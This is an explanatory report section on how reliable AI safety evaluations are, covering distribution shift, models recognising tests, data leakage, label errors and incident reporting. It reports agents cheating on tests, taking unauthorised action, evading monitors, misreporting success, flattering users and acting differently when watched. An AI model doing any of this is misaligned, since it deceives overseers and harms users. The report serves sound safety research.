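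Carlini and colleagues argue that the worst case is worth studying even when there is no attacker. Random tests are very unlikely to reveal a one-in-a-billion failure, but if a powerful attacker cannot make the system fail, it is unlikely to fail by chance. When an attack succeeds, however, as it usually does with current models, it does not show how often the failure would occur without an attacker.

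Recent evidence favours the first view for checks on an agent's work. The AI Security Institute found agents cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and later disclosed that agents in a routine test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Nobody had to supply a carefully altered input to cause this behaviour. But the agents may have used gaps that were easy to find, so these cases do not show that they search for weaknesses as thoroughly as a skilled attacker. For its 2025 report, the Institute also searched more than 2,700 records of earlier tests. It found no model reasoning about deliberately doing badly, though a few noticed that they were being tested and acted differently.

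Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify which component is under attack. An agent usually doesn't choose its inputs, so the rarity of adversarial examples is somewhat reassuring about the agent itself. But it does choose its outputs, which are the inputs to its monitors. Research on attacks is therefore most relevant to the monitors, judges and scoring systems around a model. These face the strongest pressure when their verdicts are used in training, because training then provides millions of attempts to fool them. A deployed agent may get only one attempt, if its operators shut it down after the first one they catch. This difference is a good reason to keep some checks out of training.

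It is also a reason to test monitors the way Carlini and colleagues recommend testing other defences, with a team that knows how the monitor works and tries to get harmful actions past it. The AI Security Institute has begun doing this with the internal monitors of leading AI companies. In these tests, people or other models play the part of the agent. If the real agent is better than they are at finding gaps, their failure to find one is weak evidence that the monitor will catch the agent's harmful actions.

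## Do test results hold when conditions change?

Attackers look for inputs that a test left out, but ordinary changes also produce them, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner, a tax rule changes, or a company gives its agent a new tool. Machine-learning researchers have long measured how well models perform under such changes, mostly on narrow tasks like reading medical images. With advanced AI, moving from testing to real use can itself change the conditions, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

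### Kinds of distribution shift

Let *x* be an input and *y* its right answer. P(*x*) describes how common each input is, P(*y*) how common each answer is, and P(*y* | *x*) how likely each answer is to be right for a given input.

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | P(*x*), the inputs | A model that learned to read typed invoices starts to receive handwritten ones |
| Label | P(*y*), how common each answer is | A diagnostic model from a specialist clinic moves to screening the general public |
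| Concept | P(*y* given *x*), the right answer to the same input | A tax assistant gets a familiar question after the law has changed |
| Domain | The source of the data | A tumour detector receives slides from a hospital that supplied no training data |
| Subpopulation | The mix of groups | A speech recogniser that learned mostly from adults serves mostly children |

Domain and subpopulation shifts describe where a change comes from, so they can overlap with the others.

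Label shift, a change in how common each class is, can make a model's positive results much less reliable even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases of a disease and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. About 90% of its positive results are right in a clinic where half the patients have the disease, but only about 8% are right in a screening programme where one person in 100 has it.

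### Scores before and after a shift

*WILDS* (2020) collects ten data sets with real shifts, mostly of domain and subpopulation, and compares a standard model's performance on familiar sources with its performance on new ones. On tissue slides, accuracy at spotting tumours fell from about 93% at hospitals that had supplied training data to about 70% at a new hospital. *WILDS* selected data sets with large drops and left out real shifts that did little harm to performance, so it shows that large drops happen but can't be used to estimate how often. *Wild-Time* (2022) added seven data sets that shift over time.

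D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that test scores can also hide differences between models. They trained groups of models that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The models in each group scored almost the same on ordinary test data, but their results diverged on harder tests, such as eye photographs from a type of camera not in the training data. Training had not determined how a model would handle the new camera, so a developer who picked the model with the best ordinary test score could still get one that handled the new camera poorly.

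Other studies were more encouraging. Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models across several shifts. They found that models with higher accuracy before a shift usually had higher accuracy after it, in a nearly linear relationship, though the tumour slides were one of the exceptions.

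These results are compatible. A clearly better model usually stays better after a shift, but two models with equal scores may differ in ways that can't be inferred from the scores. The straight line also describes average accuracy, but a safety engineer cares more about which mistakes remain.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system could avoid some of these mistakes if it recognised unfamiliar inputs and passed them to a person. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed a simple method that researchers still use as a baseline. It uses the probabilities that a classifier calculates from its score *f_c* for each label *c*:

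*p_c* = e^(*f_c*) / Σ e^(*f_j*)

The system calculates each label's probability by dividing the exponential of that label's score by the sum of the exponentials of all the labels' scores. If the largest probability is below a threshold, the system treats the input as unfamiliar. Developers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. For example, if an image scores 5 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "horse", the probability of "cat" is about 98%, and the image would probably pass.

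The method's basic flaw is that the probabilities must add up to 100% over the classifier's labels, so even a picture of a lorry has its 100% divided among cat, dog and horse. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the scores, so scores of −95, −99 and −100 also give "cat" 98%, even if they mean that the image resembles none of the three. Hein and colleagues (2019) proved that a common type of network gives one label a probability close to 100% when almost any input is scaled up far enough. In the example, doubling all three scores raises "cat" to 99.96%.

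Modelling the inputs directly does not reliably solve the problem. Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) trained networks on small photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how likely an image was. The networks assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs of animals and vehicles.

Detectors of unfamiliar requests can also raise many false alarms. If 1,000 of a million requests are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will raise 800 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones. It is also unclear what "unfamiliar" means for a general-purpose model, since the training data covers most subjects and a dangerous situation may look routine.

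### More accurate but not safer

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, in text form, and varied the material that came with them. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm if a doctor acted on them. In the table, "dangerous overconfidence" means that a model chose one of these options and mostly repeated it when asked again.

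| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Results of one search of a radiology website | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| A clinician's explanation supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

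A hospital choosing between the two kinds of search by accuracy would pick the multi-step version, even though it had slightly more high-risk errors and clearly more dangerous overconfidence. The difference in high-risk errors is only one or two questions per model, so the overconfidence result is stronger. The distracting sentence lowered accuracy by less than two points but raised high-risk errors by about a third.

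Confidence scores were a poor warning of high-risk errors. With the multi-step search, confidence averaged 96.8% for correct answers and 93.0% for high-risk errors, so no threshold would separate them well. The models also tended to make high-risk errors on the same questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, more than half the models chose a high-risk option when given only the question, so most voting schemes would fail on those questions.

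Wind and colleagues attribute 45% of the variation in high-risk errors to the conditions and only 8% to the model family. This probably exaggerates the role of conditions in practice, because two of the six conditions nearly revealed the answer. A hospital should still test the whole system it plans to use, including the search tool, because a score for the model alone provides little information about its riskiest errors.

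### When ability carries over and the aim does not

A model may become incompetent in new conditions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with goal misgeneralisation, in which the model competently pursues an unintended goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes an agent trained to play a video game called CoinRun. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles and monsters skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training had favoured the intended goal. Placing the coin at random in some training levels reduced the problem.

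Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed this failure, because the coin would have been in its usual place. Making the agent more skilful would not fix the problem, because it would reach the wrong place faster.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimise their largest regret rather than maximise their average reward. Regret is the best reward an agent could have earned in a level minus the reward it did earn. Suppose the coin is at the end in 99% of levels. An agent that always runs right gets 99% of the possible reward on average, so training that maximises the average may stop there. Training that minimises the largest regret cannot stop there, because the agent loses the whole reward in the other 1%. The paper proves a version of this result, and in simple grid worlds regret-based training was more robust, though it did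 not always find the ideal behaviour.

The method needs training levels in which the intended aim and its substitute lead to different behavior, and an estimate of the highest possible reward in each. Game designers can supply both, but developers of a general-purpose assistant may not know which substitute to look for. Safety researchers particularly worry that an assistant might learn to "behave well when someone is testing" instead of to "behave well". The two aims produce the same behavior in every test, just as the coin was always at the end of the level during training.

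### How well models recognise tests

A model can act on the difference between tests and real use only if it can recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a real need. The researchers chose the questions that worked best for each model.

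The results are given as the chance that a random test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a random real one, where guessing would give 50%. They ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. In all three families of closed models, the newest release tested did best. These models have since had successors, which may score higher.

The models were better at ranking transcripts than at judging any single one. In a related experiment, six models gave real transcripts an average score of about 0.5, where 1 means "test". A model this poorly calibrated would often mistake real work for a test. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly whether a transcript was a test. This measures how well they recognise tests when prompted, not how often they consider the question unprompted, and it assumes that they answer honestly.

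Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within months. Constantin (2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these models in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

Anthropic also looks for awareness that a model does not put into words. Another model reviews each test transcript with tools that translate internal activity into text, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that treating the situation as a test appears to have shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects the results from the company's reports:

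| Model | Test transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that, a reader cannot correct the other test results for it.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

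In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents at OpenAI behave when they run into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during long tasks. All six models behaved worse in tests, with lower success rates than in comparable real use, although one might expect the opposite. Some of the gap may reflect harder test situations, since deciding which situations are comparable requires judgement.

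Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them its purpose changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. For instance, an agent that thinks a locked file is a test of persistence may try to get around the lock when the testers wanted it to stop.

This may explain a result that at first seems to conflict with theirs. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt agents into cheating. The line described the task as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line reveals that the task is a test and also hints at what the testers are measuring. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the work very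 tentative.

Researchers can also weaken the internal activity associated with suspicion of a test and see how the model's behaviour changes. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's safety report, quotes Anthropic's findings that weakening this activity in Opus 4.6 modestly increased cooperation with misuse and had little effect on most other results. Anthropic also offers an innocent explanation, that the model may recognise misuse partly by checking whether a request is genuine, and may do the same in real use.

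Readings of Mythos 5.1's internal activity show awareness of being tested alongside both good and bad conduct. In a simulated conversation described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model encouraged a user who had become dependent on it to turn to friends and a therapist, while its internal activity represented the exchange as a graded exercise. In other cases, it apparently took the environment to be fake and then did something unauthorised. Most of these transcripts came from an early version and had already raised concern, so they cannot show how common either pattern is.

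The evidence shows that models sometimes behave differently when they are aware of being tested, but not in a consistent direction. A developer therefore cannot correct test results by assuming they are too optimistic and subtracting a fixed margin.

### Evident and hidden failures

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) is an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It borrows the distinction between evident and hidden failures from oil refining. An evident failure shows up in normal operation, like a flat tyre on a moving car, while a hidden failure goes unnoticed until someone needs the failed part, like a flat spare or an emergency valve stuck open.

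Engineers deal with hidden failures by testing regularly. If a valve sticks on average once in ten years and staff test it every year, it has about a 5% chance of being stuck when an emergency comes. Testing every month cuts the chance to about 0.4%. This works because the valve responds the same way to a test as to an emergency.

AI developers use tests that tempt a model to deceive or break a rule. A failed test reveals a problem, and developers may then want to train the model until it passes. This training rewards the model for passing, which it can do either by no longer misbehaving or by learning to recognise that kind of test. A pass after such training doesn't distinguish between the two, so the training may have hidden the problem rather than fixed it.

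OpenAI's o3 model shows how hard it is to tell whether a model behaves the same way outside tests as it does in them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, tracked how often the model's written reasoning mentioned graders, monitoring or rewards from outside the scenario. During training to improve the model's capabilities, which included no alignment tests, the share of alignment tests in which it said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

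In one test, an agent under pressure has a motive to falsify a log. Late in capability training, the model misbehaved in 95.2% of runs and reasoned about outside oversight in 54.9%. After further training, the released version misbehaved in 0.7% of runs and reasoned about oversight in 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell which. In another test, where high scores would block the model's release, misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8% over the same period.

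Some researchers want to make tests harder to recognise. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing descriptions of particular tests and oversight methods from training data. Cam acknowledges that the case for this still rests mainly on intuition and argument.

### Shifted tests, monitoring and staged release

An older machine-learning practice is to test a model on data from a source not used in training, such as a different hospital. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a close equivalent for advanced AI, in which the new model continues recent real conversations. This avoids much of the artificiality that lets a model recognize a test. But past conversations cannot include requests that people will make only once the new model can handle them, and OpenAI points out that outside evaluators generally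 cannot get such data because it is private.

Developers can also build tests from real incidents. In an account of its long-running agents, OpenAI reports that it paused internal use of a model after several incidents and turned them into tests. It says that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which is good evidence that the tests measured something real. But such tests cannot prevent the first incident of each kind, and if developers also use them to guide training, they need new tests to judge the result.

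Monitoring after release covers conditions that nobody predicted. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in around 2% and severe misreporting of success in another 2% or so. Some agents merged code without permission or claimed an approval that no reviewer had given. A team that spots this the next day can usually reverse the change. The next day is too late for a leaked password or a published dangerous design, so monitoring prevents that harm only if it can block the action before it takes effect.

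Staged release limits how many people an unexpected failure can reach, but a stage can end before a rare failure appears. Suppose a service that receives a billion requests a day sends 1% of them to a new model for a week. A failure that occurs once in 100 million requests has about an even chance of not appearing that week. After full release, it would occur about ten times a day.

A model could exploit this gap to escape detection by misbehaving very rarely. Anthropic tested for this ability by telling Mythos 5.1 to take a harmless action 1% of the time. The model took the action at a low but non-zero rate when the instructions supplied random characters or a procedure for generating them. When it had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 attempts per setting. This is reassuring about one strategy, but a model could instead misbehave only under a condition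 that the early stages lack, such as access to a payment system.

A staged rollout also works only if its first stage is safe enough to learn from. The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release to customers. For a model that capable, containment has to work before the first trial, because even a very cautious rollout would start too late to prevent such an attack.

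## What do surveys of errors in applied machine learning reveal?

A test result can also be wrong because someone made an ordinary mistake in building the model or the test. Researchers have catalogued such mistakes for years, mostly in systems much narrower than today's, such as image classifiers and medical predictors. Some surveys list the mistakes developers make, while others measure how much test results overstate a model's performance.

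### The faults developers meet

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, read 1,059 items from GitHub and Stack Overflow, two websites where programmers share code and discuss problems, and looked for the cause of each problem. Only 149 of the items concerned faults specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and developers supplied another 226 examples. The result is a list of 92 types of fault in five groups:

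- **Model:** the wrong kind of network, or too many or too few layers
- **Tensors and inputs:** arrays of numbers with the wrong shape or format
- **Training:** poor data, missing preparation of the data, or badly chosen settings
- **GPU usage:** mistakes in using graphics processors
- **API:** misuse of the commands in a programming library

The researchers then asked 21 other people which of these problems they had encountered. At least half had encountered problems in each of 13 of the survey's 15 categories. Faults in the training data were the most common, encountered by 95%, and most of those people called them critical.

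The commonest faults depended heavily on where the researchers looked:

| Fault | Examples online | Examples in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Missing preparation of the data | 11 | 22 |
| Array of the wrong shape | 21 | 5 |
| Input of the wrong shape for a layer | 16 | 2 |
| Wrong preparation of the data | 2 | 15 |
| Unsuitable network structure | 1 | 15 |
| Too little training data | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong labels in the training data | 1 | 12 |

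An array of the wrong shape often stops the program with an error message, so the developer goes online for help. Too little training data produces a model that runs but works badly, and a list drawn only from public posts would have missed this fault. Some faults in the data's format also produce no error message, as when one interviewee loaded data with its dimensions in the wrong order and the program still ran.

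Humbatova and colleagues checked 100 random bug reports and fixes from projects that used deep learning and found that 97 concerned general programming mistakes unrelated to deep learning. Software engineers already have good methods for finding such mistakes.

### Collections of faults that were not real

Researchers also build tools to find and repair deep-learning faults, and test these tools on collections of past faults. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined five such collections. They counted a fault as realistic if the collection kept the developer's original code, fix and training data, and the data resembled what a real project would use. Of 305 faults they could assess, 47 met all these conditions.

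In one case, a developer asked why a model of chemical toxicity never predicted a negative number. The makers of the collection trained the model on the list of correct answers that the developer had posted as an illustration, arranged in eight columns, instead of on the developer's data. Jahangirova and colleagues also tried to reproduce 90 faults, after relaxing the data requirements for array-shape faults, and succeeded with 49. A repair tool that does well on these collections may therefore do much worse on a developer's actual problem.

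Testers can instead create artificial faults by damaging a trained network. But *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) found that these faults resemble real ones less closely than faults introduced before training, such as wrong labels. Each fault introduced before training requires training a new model, which a developer can do hundreds of times with a small classifier but not with one of the largest language models.

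### How leakage inflates a score

Data leakage occurs when a model is developed or tested using information that would not be available in real use. This usually makes the test score too high. In the simplest case, a test question also appears in the training data, but leakage can be much harder to see.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients have a disease, and half of them do. The data include each patient's postcode, which has no connection with the disease, and every postcode has two patients. A developer replaces each postcode in the whole data set with the share of its patients who have the disease, and only then sets some patients aside as a test.

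Each patient's own diagnosis now makes up half of that number. A sick patient's postcode shows 50% or 100%, depending on the other patient, and a healthy patient's shows 0% or 50%. If we pick one sick and one healthy patient at random, the sick one has the higher number three times in four, and otherwise they tie. A common score called AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the sick patient ranks higher, with a tie counting as half:

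AUC = 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.875

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1, so the postcode looks like an excellent predictor. For new patients, whose diagnoses nobody knows yet, it would score 0.5. With 50 patients per postcode, the same mistake gives only about 0.58, because each patient's diagnosis makes up a fiftieth of the number.

Real models also have useful inputs, so the leak usually adds less. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) added a meaningless category to eight data sets and deliberately made this mistake. AUC rose by 0.059 on average with about two cases per category, and by 0.006 with about 50. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured other mistakes on up to 2,047 data sets.

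| Mistake | Average rise in AUC | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Trying ten random starting points and reporting the best | 0.045 | Roth |
| Trying several models and reporting the best test score | 0.040 | Roth |
| Using test outcomes to encode a category, with about five cases in each | 0.024 | Sharma |
| Choosing the input variables with the test data included | 0.019 | Sharma |
| Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data | 0.015 | Sharma |
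| Rescaling the training and test data together | About 0 | Both |

According to Roth, textbooks warn most about the last mistake. Developers can easily make the first two without noticing, because neither involves putting test data into the training set. These two become less serious as the test grows, and the effect of choosing the best starting point disappears at about 5,000 examples. Both studies used tabular data and conventional models, so their figures cannot be applied to language models.

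### Civil wars and chest scans

Leakage has also produced false scientific findings. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) group eight types of leakage into three families. Developers may fail to separate the test data from the training data. They may give the model an input it should not have, such as a patient's blood-pressure drugs when the task is to predict high blood pressure. Or the test cases may differ from those the claim is about, for example when developers claim that a model works on new patients but test it on patients from the training data.

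Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined 12 studies that predict civil wars. Four claimed that complex machine learning did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four contained leakage, and Kapoor and Narayanan found no errors in the other eight. After correction, the advantage disappeared in three of the four and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC in the fourth. According to *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, an account of the same project, the errors could be found only by examining the code, not by reading the papers.

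One of the four studies filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Sharma found almost no effect from that mistake, but tested only its simplest form, in which values are missing at random and the developer replaces each with the column's median. The type of mistake does not reliably indicate how much damage it does.

Kapoor and Narayanan first counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. Their list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields when they last updated it in May 2024. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they say this is probably a vast underestimate. Most of the reviews behind the list examined papers without checking their code. The list also cannot give a general error rate. Among the reviews that report how many papers they covered,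 the share of papers affected ranges from 15% in one on neuroimaging to 100% in two others.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built many models to diagnose the disease, or predict its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found 2,212 studies from that year and assessed the 61 that were relevant and documented well enough. They judged none of the models fit for clinical use, although many that used X-rays had reported accuracies between 88% and 99%.

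Several studies used children as the comparison group, so a model could score well by distinguishing children from adults. Some public collections accepted images from anyone, and nobody could confirm that the patients had the disease. One team tested its model on a data set that it believed was independent but that contained both of its training sets. Only 12 of the 61 studies tested on data from a separate source.

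Roberts and colleagues excluded most of the other relevant papers because their descriptions were too incomplete. For instance, 132 deep-learning papers did not adequately explain how their developers chose the final model. Some of those models may have worked, but a hospital could not have told which ones from the papers.

A simpler way to find errors is to check whether the performance figures in a paper are consistent with each other. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) cites a study that did this for medical image processing and found inconsistencies in about 30 of 100 highly cited papers.

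### Mistakes in the answer key

Even when training and test data are properly separated, some labels in the test set may be wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such errors in ten widely used data sets. A program flagged labels that looked wrong, and five people then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest sets. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, with 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits, about 6% for ImageNet and 10% for a collection of sketches. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the labels that the program had not flagged.

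Correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked overall. On the mislabelled examples, however, larger models were more likely to reproduce the incorrect label, apparently because they had learned the labellers' habits along with the subject. In a data set with more such errors, a developer who relied on the uncorrected test labels would choose the worse model.

Label errors limit safety tests more severely than they limit ordinary tests. A shop that sorts product photographs may not mind if 3% of its test labels are wrong. But suppose a safety test has 10,000 cases and the model truly fails on ten of them. If 330 labels are wrong, those ten failures will be hard to find among hundreds of false ones. The test may also count a real failure as a success, if the label is wrong in the same way as the model's answer.

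### Deliberate and accidental failures

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a joint project of Microsoft and Harvard, lists 11 intentional failures, such as altering an input or contaminating the training data, and six unintended ones, such as side effects and incomplete testing. Only four of the intentional failures involve breaking the usual rules of computer access. In the others, the attacker uses the system much as any customer would, so a company that looks only for break-ins will miss them.

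The catalogue defines an unintended failure as an outcome that is "formally correct but completely unsafe". This definition largely excludes the most common faults in the survey by Humbatova and colleagues, which are plain mistakes in preparing data or building a network. A company that used only this catalogue to plan its checks could overlook these mistakes.

The same weakness can cause failures with or without an attacker. Siva Kumar and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users deliberately corrupted through the Twitter conversations it learned from. OpenAI had a similar problem without an attacker when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began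 withdrawing it on 28 April.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), posted on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its training used signals such as users' thumbs-up ratings. People may well approve of a flattering answer, even if a month of such answers harms them. In the older surveys' terms, the company had trained on a poor stand-in for what it wanted.

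OpenAI also made an ordinary mistake in testing GPT-4o, because none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It reports that its evaluations and a small trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI concluded that it should treat behavioural problems like other safety risks in testing, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025).

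### How an ordinary bug could invalidate a safety claim

Machine-learning developers usually want a high score, so they look for bugs that lower it. They have less reason to look for such bugs in a test for dangerous abilities, where a low score is good news.

The most common fault Humbatova and colleagues found was failing to prepare the data, which could easily affect a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. A chat model expects text in the format it saw during training, including markers that show who is speaking. If the test program leaves these out, the model may give confused answers. The company could then conclude that the model lacks the knowledge to help, even though a user of the finished product would get much better answers.

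A bug can also hide failures completely. Suppose a company sends a model 10,000 dangerous requests, and the model gives detailed, harmful answers to 300 of them. Long answers take more time to generate, and the test program records a blank for any answer that takes over 30 seconds. The grading program then counts each blank as a refusal. If all 300 harmful answers exceed the limit, the company sees no failures. By the 3/*N* rule for tests with no failures, it would claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%, when the true rate is 3%.

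Researchers can check for this bug by giving the test program answers that people have already judged harmful, including very long ones, and seeing whether it reports them, whereas sending more requests would not reveal it. Chemists similarly run a known sample through an instrument before trusting a negative result.

Choosing the best of several versions can also make a model look safer than it is, because many safety tests are small. If ten versions of a model each behave safely 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the best score among them on a test of 100 cases will be about 94% by luck alone. A company that releases that version and publishes its score will understate the rate of unsafe behaviour by roughly 40%, from 10% to about 6%. Retesting the chosen version on new cases removes this error.

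Agents can also create something like leakage during a test. In Kouremetis's audit of cybersecurity tasks, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating. An agent that cheated at that rate and solved 60% of the tasks would have solved only about 38% without cheating. A company that used the 60% figure to choose an agent to defend its network would be relying on skill the agent had not shown.

Test questions may also appear in a language model's training data, because developers collect so much public text. Roth and Sharma both found that copied examples helped flexible models more than simple ones. Neither tested language models, but language models can memorise long passages, so the effect on them could be large. A model might refuse the exact requests in a public safety test but answer the same requests when they are reworded.

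### What fault surveys leave out

Humbatova and colleagues used only Stack Overflow questions with an accepted answer, starting with the most viewed. This was sensible because they needed to know the cause of each fault, but it selected problems that someone had noticed, asked about and solved. Faults that nobody noticed, or that ended a project, had little chance of being included.

The surveys also lack figures for exposure, meaning how often developers had the chance to make each mistake. There were 33 examples of missing data preparation and 13 of wrong labels, but the first mistake is not necessarily more likely in a given project, because developers may find it more often. For the same reason, multiplying these counts by a measure of harm would not give a level of risk.

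An update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, and they complained within days. If the update had instead made the model slightly worse at noticing flaws in code, users might have blamed their own programs for months. A survey of published postmortems would therefore include obvious failures like the flattery but very few subtle ones.

### Incident reporting in aviation and AI

Airlines deal with some of these gaps by collecting information before anyone is hurt. They record data from ordinary flights, report near misses as well as accidents, and undergo regular safety audits. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Because airlines know how many flights they operate, analysts can calculate the rate of events as well as the number.

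Public databases of AI incidents are much harder to compile, because they rely largely on published articles and voluntary submissions, and there is no settled definition of an incident. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Report 2957* lists the review of COVID-19 models under an incident entry about models "allegedly flagged for methodological flaws and underlying biases". The University of Cambridge's *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2* puts the number of models at more than 300, so counting this entry as equal to an entry about one crash would make little sense.

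Trends in such a database are also hard to interpret. If reports double in a year while use of AI triples, the number of reports per use has fallen by a third. Reports can rise only because journalists have become more interested in the subject. The databases are still useful for finding examples, which analysts can use to suggest scenarios in a hazard analysis.

AI companies could supply much of the missing information. They know how many hours their agents work and how often a monitor blocks an action. A blocked attempt to delete a customer's files is a near miss, and so is a faulty safety test that someone catches the day before release. Published accounts of such events would help other companies check for the same faults. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, criticised OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o update as thin, but compared the second to a good postmortem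 of a service outage. OpenAI published both explanations because the public had already seen the problem, whereas airlines also report events that no passenger noticed.

Reporting helps only if someone acts on it in time. Lion Air flew a 737 MAX again after a near miss, and the plane crashed, even though aviation has decades of practice at learning from such incidents.

Past incidents also reveal little about failures that have never happened. For example, none of the 92 fault types describes a model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour. But a catalogue can include a failure before it causes an accident. Siva Kumar and colleagues included reward hacking in 2019, when the evidence came mostly from research on simple agents and games. They described a system that acts in unintended ways because its stated reward differs from the true one, and that description fits many coding agents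 that now cheat on their tasks.

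## How is the evidence turned into a decision to deploy?

After the tests and analyses, someone has to decide whether to release the model, even though the evidence is still incomplete. Safety engineers have two main tools for this decision. Probabilistic risk assessment combines the evidence into an estimate of how often people will be harmed. A safety case presents the evidence as an argument that other people can challenge.

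### Multiplying through a chain of events

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large probabilistic risk assessment, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the study broke the failure of a reactor into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. The study used fault trees and event trees, which work forward from an initial fault and branch wherever a safeguard may hold or fail.

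The table shows one branch of an event tree for criminals who want an AI model's help to attack hospitals. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Criminals try to get the model's help | 200 times a year |
| The model's safeguards fail to stop them | 10% |
| They break into a hospital's network | 20% |
| They lock its records before anyone notices | 25% |
| A patient dies because of the disruption | 2% |

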